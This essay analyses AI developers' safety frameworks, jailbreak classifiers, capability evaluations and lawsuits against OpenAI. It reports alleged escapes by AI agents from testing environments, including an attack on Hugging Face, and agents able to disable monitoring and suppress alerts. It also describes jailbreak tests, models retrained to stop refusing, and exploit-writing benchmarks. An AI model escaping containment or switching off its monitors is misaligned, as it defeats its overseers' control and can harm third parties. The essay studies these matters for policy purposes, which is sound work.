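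Anthropic also tested how useful a jailbreak would be to a novice. Twenty-four people with technical backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which did about equally well. Apparently the jailbreak degraded the model's answers so much that they gave no clear benefit. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade answers as much. Still, the trial tested how much of a model's usefulness survives a successful jailbreak, which benchmark scores can't show.

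Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found it helpful. Staff had to collect information from many parts of the company, which he says put them in a much better position to see where the safeguards were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most. Anthropic has also said that the report improved its understanding, but neither Karnofsky nor the company names a belief that changed as a result.

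Some of the weak points are visible in the public version. Most of the large-scale attacks had been on earlier classifiers, which were larger than the ones in use. The classifiers attacked in the public challenge covered chemical weapons, whereas Opus 4's at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic also conceded that its protection was weaker against someone who needed help only briefly, and that it was not confident about how likely such a person was to succeed. A researcher could study this by varying how long novices have access to a model.

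The report also affects decisions after the launch. If staff learn of a change that could materially weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer has to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. One sign they watch for is jailbreaks selling on the black market for more than Anthropic's own reward. Any change to the classifiers must also be explained, a requirement Karnofsky welcomes. The report resembles a scientific hypothesis in that staff wrote down what they expected and what would count against it. It would be a better one if Anthropic also published how often effective jailbreaks had been available.

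### Would the research have happened anyway?

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. He says researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. In announcing version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) likewise counted the classifiers among the old version's successes. Both judgements come from insiders looking back, but Sharma and colleagues' footnote from January 2025 supports them. So does the company's announcement a few days later, in which it said it hoped the classifiers would let it release models that had passed the weapons threshold.

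Some defence would probably have appeared anyway, because researchers were already studying jailbreaks, and Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on filtering a model's output. Karnofsky's claim is more modest than it sounds, because he attributes much of the benefit to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling access to Claude ran the same checks. He thinks that without a public goal, some people would have prioritised this work and others wouldn't, and the defences would have stayed weak.

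On this account, the policy did more to get the research used than to prompt it, but the two effects are hard to separate. Once Anthropic had to run classifiers on its best model, false alarms annoyed customers and the extra computing cost money. This gave the company a commercial reason to pay for the cheaper and more accurate system of 2026. It might not have had that reason if the first version had remained a research prototype.

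A comparison with other developers doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic says some companies have since introduced biological-weapons classifiers like its own. Those companies may have copied Anthropic, been prompted by their own frameworks, or acted for unrelated reasons. A leading developer with no framework would make a better comparison.

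Both of Anthropic's successes also concern safeguards, while the argument began with determinations. For determinations, the supposed advantage of a precise question has largely failed to appear. Anthropic found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and even a well-resourced trial could leave the risk uncertain, as happened with Claude Opus 4. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A team defending a safeguard can attack it, see where it fails and repair it within weeks, which is probably why Anthropic has learned more from its work on safeguards.

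### Which goals work as forcing functions

Anthropic's policy also put pressure on its security staff, with mixed results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. The most unusual is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to copy them slowly, giving staff more time to detect the theft. Anthropic called the limits "a forcing function" because they made staff find out how data was flowing out of its systems, and it said this had already helped them detect and respond to threats.

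The company needed this knowledge and might otherwise have gone without it. Karnofsky also thinks it was good that the policy made Anthropic build up its security capacity faster, though he is less sure that protecting the model weights deserved to come first.

The requirements were uneven. The policy expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. The policy also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Karnofsky found two interpretations among the staff, and this exclusion made the official one easier to meet.

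Karnofsky attributes the difference between the two cases to how hard the goals were. He thinks a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, as resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be. The security goal could be read in two ways, one achievable but unambitious and the other ambitious but unrealistic. The next level up would have required protection against state-backed attackers, and he says the sense of urgency disappeared at that point. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

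This explanation is plausible, but Karnofsky gave it knowing which goals Anthropic had reached. When the company committed to resisting jailbreaks, nobody had shown that this was possible without unacceptable drawbacks. If companies choose only goals they are confident of reaching, they may lose the research that less certain goals would require.

Version 3 of the policy tries to strike a balance with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which Anthropic will grade its own progress. One goal, plainly a research problem, is to develop a way of attacking its own systems, probably with heavy automation, that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its reward programme do together. Anthropic no longer says it will delay a model if it misses such a goal. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure, though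 he calls this an open question.

Even where the pressure worked, Karnofsky is unsure that the result justified the effort. He asks whether strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics is better than moderate resistance on many. Nobody has published an account of what the same researchers would otherwise have done. Karnofsky also suggests that a novice with a biological weapon isn't the gravest danger AI could pose, but he thinks what Anthropic learned in building the defence will help against other kinds of misuse. Sharma and colleagues go further, saying that new rules could adapt the classifiers to threats from misaligned models, but they tested the classifiers only against people trying to extract forbidden information.

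## The case that the teams need stricter compliance

People who want stricter compliance think the risk of embarrassment is far too weak to replace Anthropic's old commitment to pause when a model became too capable for its safeguards. They think an assessment team can do good research and write honest reports but still be unable to hold back a launch, because its employer writes the rules, picks the tests and can change both.

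Some of the companies' practices fit this description. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive can decide without it. Anthropic changed its warning thresholds for a virology trial after a model had come close to reaching them. These arrangements may have been sensible, but a rule can stop a launch only if the company can't rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

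### A promise its author can change

Karnofsky defended Anthropic's new policy in a post in February 2026, and several replies objected to the dropped commitment. One commenter said that Anthropic employees had claimed on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. The same commenter argued that the policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because an unwritten condition mattered more than all the written ones. If the company's leaders didn't think pausing was a good idea, the commenter argued, they would change the policy. The commenter wrote that nobody has committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

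Another critic, who writes as aysja, said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but it instead removed the rule that tied safeguards to capabilities. For many supporters that rule was the whole point of the policy, and aysja thought some had made career decisions because of it.

The old policy did let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Critics read this exception as an emergency provision. They argued that if the commitment had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have said so directly.

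Some people had never believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that he would feel betrayed if he had ever trusted the policy at all, and that he had been right to call it empty. One reader looked for a written prediction and couldn't find one, though someone else remembered him making such predictions to Anthropic staff at an event in 2024. His complaint is hard to reconcile with aysja's, since people don't plan careers around a promise they know to be empty.

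Neither description quite matches what happened. The policy had some force, because it helped get Anthropic to build its classifiers and accept their cost. But when following it might have meant pausing while competitors carried on, Anthropic changed it. People who wanted the policy to hold back launches cared most about cases like this.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered that he had always thought of the first policy as version 1. He said that other projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to rules that could change only in their details. In earlier writing he had suggested escape clauses for companies whose competitors didn't cooperate, and had relied on voluntary policies leading to regulation. The commenter who had heard about the mast accepted this, and said the complaint was about what other employees had promised. Karnofsky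 guessed there was some truth in such complaints but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen.

He also thinks that rules written early can force people to do the wrong work, and he worries that the limits on outgoing data did this at Anthropic. He describes pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds. That pressure would presumably have been worse if Anthropic had been unable to amend the policy, since such a finding would then have been the only way to avoid a pause.

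An advocate of strictness can argue that this is why somebody else should make the finding. Karnofsky partly agrees. He grants in his post that "we can't leave this up to the companies", although one reader wished he had written more than one sentence about it.

It's less clear what the stricter rules should have been. Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, but one participant in the discussion knew of no critics who had proposed clearer ones at the time that still look good in hindsight, and asked for examples. Another replied that proposing thresholds was not the critics' job, and that a developer who can't clearly explain why its systems won't kill everyone shouldn't build them. On this view, ambiguity is a reason not to go ahead, whereas the frameworks let the company decide how much weight to give it.

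A California law, SB 53, goes some way towards making the safety commitments that developers wrote for themselves legally binding. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group, the Midas Project, used the law in February to accuse OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI disputes the accusation. Such a law can catch a company that ignores its safety framework, but it does much less about one that writes a weak framework. It may even encourage vague wording, since a company is easier to sue over a precise promise.

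### Robinson's essay

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He explained his resignation in an October 2026 essay for the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he thinks that AI companies, including OpenAI, aren't nearly careful enough, and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next.

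He mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and he wants companies to put more emphasis on safety expertise and research before they develop more capable systems, because he thinks capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, or how to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values.

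Robinson therefore fits awkwardly into the argument about compliance offices and research groups. He asks for more rigour, although someone who had overseen a dozen safety reports might be expected to complain about them. He also doesn't seem to think OpenAI is learning enough from its launches, since he wants the research to come before the next advance in capabilities. His judgement deserves serious attention because he has seen more launches from the inside than almost any other public critic, though other people who worked on the same launches might judge them differently.

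OpenAI responded that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back "when we need to slow down". If that's true, it already does part of what Robinson wants. But OpenAI decides when it needs to slow down, so the statement won't reassure anyone who objects to the company judging itself.

Strict rules also depend on employees being able to report violations. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three workers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Both explanations could be true, since a worker who raises an alarm may share information that the company considers sensitive. If employees can't tell what they're allowed to share, they may keep quiet about breaches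 that a stricter system would need them to report.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of advanced models, including the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the testing environment. It also alleges that OpenAI had told the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight.

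If a court finds that OpenAI had adequate policies and didn't follow them, that would be strong evidence for the third position, because more research wouldn't have fixed the problem. But these allegations concern how OpenAI contains and monitors its models during training and testing, while most of an assessment team's duties under the framework prepare for a release. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, so stricter compliance with it would do little about a High model that escapes during testing.

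The complaint also faults OpenAI for deliberately leaving out or removing protections while it trains and experiments with models. But assessment teams need model variants that rarely refuse, so a ban on removing safeguards during tests would make the tests less informative. A rule about the strength of the testing environment and who monitors it would avoid this problem.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. *California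 sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe.

Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number could reflect poor control, careful record-keeping or both. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

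The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 cases as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently, and it could also make the company give up profits. An order to change how OpenAI works would probably matter more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could give a fuller account of what happened. That evidence might show whether staff warned about the testing environment and how managers responded, which neither side's public statements can establish. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

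An order against one company would leave Karnofsky's worry about competitors in place. Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same state unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. If a court put the same requirements on all five companies, none could argue that complying would let the other four get ahead, though developers outside the court's reach could still pull ahead.

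### Nuclear power, aviation and cars

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have used a gentler comparison than Robinson's. They likened AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made driving safer without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Societies could learn about car safety gradually because each crash harms only a few people. But the severe harms that the Preparedness Framework covers, as OpenAI defines them, look more like reactor accidents than car crashes.

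Nuclear engineers list the accidents a plant must survive and build several barriers against each, so that no single failure can cause a disaster. The operator must then convince a regulator before starting the reactor. In aviation, a regulator has to approve a new type of aircraft, crews work through checklists, and investigators from outside the airline study crashes. AI developers could copy much of this without first settling what their models can do. For instance, they could be required to get an outsider's permission before launching a model, or to report every escape from a test environment. Karnofsky accepts that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power. He doesn't think there is, and he fears that overreaching could do harm.

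Procedures work less well against hazards that nobody has identified. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had met its regulators' requirements. After one broke up in flight in January 1954, engineers made dozens of changes to guard against the causes they could think of, and the aircraft went back into service. Another broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then repeatedly pressurised a Comet's fuselage in a water tank until it failed. The test showed that metal fatigue could crack the cabin far sooner than anyone had expected, a danger that following the existing requirements more carefully would not have revealed.

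Several layers of protection can fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was higher than the designers had allowed for, and it disabled nearly all of the plant's backup generators. AI agents can also interfere with the layers themselves. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A second monitor adds little protection if an agent can switch it off in the same way as the first.

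How much strict procedures would help therefore depends on how well people understand each hazard. California and OpenAI disagree about this even for the July attack. Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable", and the complaint says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI called it unprecedented. Both could be right, since people can foresee that a capable agent might escape a weak test environment without foreseeing how. Foreseeing the risk of escape is enough to justify strict rules on isolation and monitoring, provided staff keep attacking their own defences to find routes they haven't thought of.

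The biological thresholds are harder to enforce. A regulator who applied Anthropic's old thresholds to the letter would have been enforcing something the company itself found ambiguous. A nuclear-style rule could refuse permission until the developer had shown that its model was safe. But if Barnett and Thiergart are right that no amount of testing can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, a developer might never pass by testing alone. It would also need strong evidence about its safeguards or a better science of evaluation. Without either, the rule would amount to a ban on more capable models, which some of the people who replied to Karnofsky would be content with.

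## Do the teams' published papers open new questions?

If the crowding-out argument is right, the papers should mostly rerun old tests and rarely describe a danger that nobody had already listed. Defenders of framework duties expect new methods that outsiders can also use. People who want stricter compliance predict little about the quality of the papers, but they expect that even good research will often not change what a company releases.

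One can compare these predictions by checking whether a framework already tracked the danger each paper studies, whether outsiders can reuse the method, whether the result changed a determination or a safeguard, and whether the assessment team wrote the paper. Authorship matters because developers also employ other safety researchers, and crediting an alignment group's paper to the people who handle launches would overstate those people's freedom. System cards are a poor test because a developer publishes one with a model whether or not anyone has learned something.

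### Biology, from written answers to the laboratory

The oldest of the biology papers is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published soon after the first version of the company's framework. The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Participants had up to five hours to write answers to five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. An outside virologist graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

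On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study of this size could have detected only very large effects. The researchers also acknowledged that they didn't know how big an improvement would have to be to matter. Participants' searches showed that published protocols were easier to find than the researchers had expected. If so, a would-be attacker's main obstacle may be something other than information, and a test of written answers would not measure it.

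Outsiders can copy this study's design but can't rerun the test, because OpenAI withheld the tasks and marking scheme to avoid spreading dangerous information. No release depended on the result, since GPT-4 had already been on sale for ten months.

In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach its high-risk level in biology. OpenAI soon treated one product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level. In a post on its plans for biology, OpenAI wrote that it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It was tightening them before any large public trial had shown whether models help novices do the physical work.

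The best public evidence on that came from outside the companies. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other half had the internet with language models blocked. Participants received no protocols or technical help and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used harmless materials to test the skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence: accurate pipetting, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the samples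 didn't know which group had submitted them.

The main outcome was success at the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. People with models also tended to get further before failing. Their completion rate was higher for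 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

The most useful finding for a threat model is that novices struggled more with DNA assembly than with cell culture. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. But 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the group with models succeeded at it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Far fewer people completed the DNA assembly, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Choosing a sequence takes no manual skill, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems already make fewer such errors. The obstacle that held novices back in 2025 may therefore not last as long as one that depended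 on manual skill.

Oddly, between the second and eighth weeks, participants using the models lost some faith in them, while those without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with its design and operation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although the researchers say that funders had no authority over the design. The trial was therefore not independent of the industry, though it was separate from any one company's launch.

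Both sides of the argument about crowding out can cite the study. Its question is close to the one in OpenAI's High threshold, and the companies' own staff contributed to the answer. But no company's team ran it, and the novices worked for eight weeks, a long time in AI development. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out during that period.

Assessment teams could also easily copy the way the trial changed its threshold for success. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original amount. They did this before learning who had used the models, which makes it hard to choose a threshold that suits the result. Outsiders have no such assurance about the warning threshold that Anthropic moved between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

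### Training a model to do harm

OpenAI's clearest use of research in a release decision was for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it made public in August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, and the developer can't take the model back. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as a skilled attacker could with a computing budget of a million dollars or more.

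They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser and specialised questions. Some of these questions required it to find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. They trained a separate version to hack, using security puzzles as practice.

The retrained biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1, an open model already available to download. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

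The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement of o3. OpenAI had classed that model below High, and Stein-Perlman had complained that the company never explained how it knew. If o3 was closer to the threshold than OpenAI believed, the retrained gpt-oss probably was too. The comparison with other open models is more reliable. The researchers didn't retrain those models, so they probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added.

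They also learned something they didn't need for the decision. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological material in gpt-oss's training data, hoping to make the model less dangerous. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This negative result is useful to any developer counting on the safeguard.

OpenAI had already included the danger in its framework, and outside researchers had been removing refusals from open models since at least 2023. Wallace and colleagues added a serious attempt by a developer to do this to its own model before release. They described the training only in outline and did not publish the retrained weights, so another developer could follow the approach but would need its own training system and data.

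### Tests of AI research skill

Some thresholds concern whether a model could speed up AI research. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictive models. The OpenAI researchers screened 586 competitions by hand and kept 75. An agent gets the data and has 24 hours to produce an entry, which earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entries.

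The best agent used OpenAI's o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of competitions, or 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each. An older model, GPT-4o, won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7%, depending only on the scaffold. Testing GPT-4o with only the worst scaffold would have missed most of its ability.

*PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on research instead of competitions. An agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and must reproduce its results, writing the code from scratch. A language model grades the attempt against a detailed marking scheme that the paper's original authors approved. OpenAI's researchers also released a cheaper version that grades the code without running it.

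Tejal Patwardhan worked on both the 2024 biology study and MLE-bench, and Giulio Starace worked on both benchmarks. An overlapping group at OpenAI therefore seems to have spent more than a year building tests, so launches probably didn't take all its time. But the MLE-bench byline gives only the company's name, so it doesn't show how much launch work these people did.

Outsiders have reused the tests, though often for a different purpose. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its agent beat every rival on MLE-bench, and presents this as a sign that the agent can outdo most human researchers on some complex tasks. *AutoMLGen* (2025) describes MLE-bench as the usual way to measure an agent's engineering skill. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small part of PaperBench to evaluate a new way of representing scientific knowledge for agents. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI's safety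 researchers have given people who want to automate AI research a target. OpenAI even set aside seven extra competitions for people developing agents.

It's hard to see how a team could avoid this, because the thresholds concern the skill itself, and an accurate measure of that skill will interest anyone who wants to improve it. Outsiders who build a better agent also help the safety case in one respect, because they show that the developer's score was too low. Nobody has measured whether that benefit outweighs any speedup in the research, and a company that profits from faster research has little reason to find out.

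*FML-bench* (2025) argues that MLE-bench rewards tasks such as managing data pipelines and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. If that's right, an agent tuned to the benchmark may not have become much better at research, but the benchmark would also be a poor guide to the danger the frameworks describe. The 2024 scores no longer matter much for determinations anyway. Later agents have scored higher, and by February 2026 Anthropic had stopped relying on most of its own automated tests of AI research ability.

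In biology, publishing a test carries a more direct risk, because an attacker could use it to train a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues trained their deliberately dangerous model partly on a section of LAB-Bench and on WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. A team that keeps its test private may therefore be acting responsibly, even though outsiders can't check or reuse its work.

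### Cyberattacks

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes early tests of hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation (whether an agent could acquire resources and improve itself) and situational awareness. To test situational awareness, staff gave models an incentive to reason about the computer systems around them and modify them. Without hints, the models generally failed to notice opportunities to do so. In the hacking tests, the models could solve entry-level challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning.

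DeepMind researchers later asked whether such challenges covered the right parts of an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 records of people trying to use AI in real cyberattacks. They chose seven common kinds of attack, such as phishing, and looked for the steps where attackers needed the most time or expertise, on the theory that AI does the most damage by making such steps faster or easier. Phuong and colleagues (2024), also at DeepMind, had already used realistic simulated environments and forecasts. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted their results to also help defenders decide where to spend money.

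They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds such tests. The model solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks such as avoiding detection, but in only 6.25% of attempts to exploit software flaws. This may be partly because the evasion tasks, as the researchers suggest, required fewer long strings of exact commands. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that developers' tests neglect evasion, persistence inside a network, and reconnaissance. Other developers can copy the analysis but not the challenges, which are kept private so that models aren't trained on the answers.

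The weakness at exploiting flaws didn't last. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on three newer benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of them, and no other model did so for any under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the intended flaws within a two-hour limit per task, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. On SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own test of theft from blockchain contracts, it stole a simulated $35 million.

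These results came too late to affect the release. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a programme for people who defend software, largely because internal tests had shown how well the model could write exploits. Anthropic said it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public benchmark of exploit writing was then hard enough to measure the model. Academic researchers led ExploitBench and ExploitGym, with some help from AI companies, so much of the new measurement came from outside the assessment team.

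This work is partly publicity. Anthropic's model came first on all three tests, and the post ends with job openings. But ExploitBench's creators checked Anthropic's results and transcripts, and Anthropic released SCONE-bench for others to use. The findings also supported withholding a valuable product from most customers.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied attackers instead of models in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and matched what each had done to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share of accounts scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample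 wasn't random because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

Their most interesting case was a spying campaign that received the maximum score of 100. The attackers used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. They stood out because they built a system in which Claude linked the stages of an attack and decided for itself what to do next. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for this. Anthropic updated its classifiers as a result of the study and began developing ways to detect attacks that an AI system carries out largely by itself.

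It isn't clear how much of this work the assessment team did. The post appears on a blog that Anthropic says is for the Frontier Red Team and occasionally other teams. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is labeled both Policy and Frontier Red Team, and some of the data came from the company's Threat Intelligence team.

### Old dangers and new ones

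| Work | Did a framework already track the danger? | Can outsiders reuse the method? | Did the result change a determination or safeguard? | Did the assessment team write it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini*, early tests | Mostly; situational awareness is arguable | In outline | No reported change | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biology study | Yes | The design, but not the tasks | No reported change | Probably; OpenAI presented it as framework work |
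| Chan and colleagues, MLE-bench | Yes | Yes, with public code | No reported change | Probably |
| *PaperBench* | Yes | Yes, including a cheaper version | No reported change | Probably |
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Yes | In outline | Yes; it contributed to the decision to release | Unclear |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, cyberattacks | Yes | The analysis, but not the challenges | No reported change | Probably in part; they thank "the larger Frontier Safety team" |
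| Cheng and colleagues, exploits | Yes, at OpenAI | Yes | Earlier internal tests did; the benchmarks came later | Probably; it is on the team's blog |
| Guru and colleagues, banned accounts | Yes, in broad terms | The scoring approach, but not the account data | Yes; Anthropic updated its classifiers | Perhaps in part |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory trial | Yes | Yes, with a public analysis plan and code | No reported change | No; Active Site ran it |

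Most of the eight company publications contain a new method or a new set of tests, which is evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out argument. MLE-bench and the 2024 biology study grew directly out of attempts to measure what frameworks track. System cards still include old tests, but those tests are not the main content of these papers.

The advocates of strictness have a better case, because only three of the eight company publications have a clear connection to a decision, and for Mythos Preview the decision came before the benchmarks. The gpt-oss study supported a release, while the two Anthropic cases led to more caution. But companies seldom explain which evidence settled a determination, so the lack of a reported change doesn't prove that there was none.

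None of the eight papers clearly introduces a threat model that no framework tracked. Google's test of situational awareness comes closest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both covered a model's ability to act autonomously by the end of 2023, so whether the test was new depends on how broadly one reads "autonomy". DeepMind's framework later included levels for misalignment, and a situational awareness test is an obvious starting point for those.

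The self-directed attacks that Guru and colleagues describe were missing from MITRE ATT&CK, but that is a catalogue of hackers' techniques, not a developer's safety framework. OpenAI was already testing in 2025 whether models could carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end. The study is still a real refinement, because it suggests that counting an attacker's techniques is a poor way to judge the danger. Like DeepMind's paper on neglected stages of attack, it began with records of what criminals and spies had actually done, which a team that only tested unreleased models would never see.

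Some of the team's other work is less closely tied to the frameworks. In Project Fetch, in November 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude helped its staff do complex tasks with a robot dog, to explore how models might affect the physical world. No launch required the experiment, which shows that staff had time for other research. None of the main categories in the three companies' frameworks covers robots, but Project Fetch isn't yet a threat model, because Anthropic presented it as an open question about what models can do and didn't describe who would cause harm or how.

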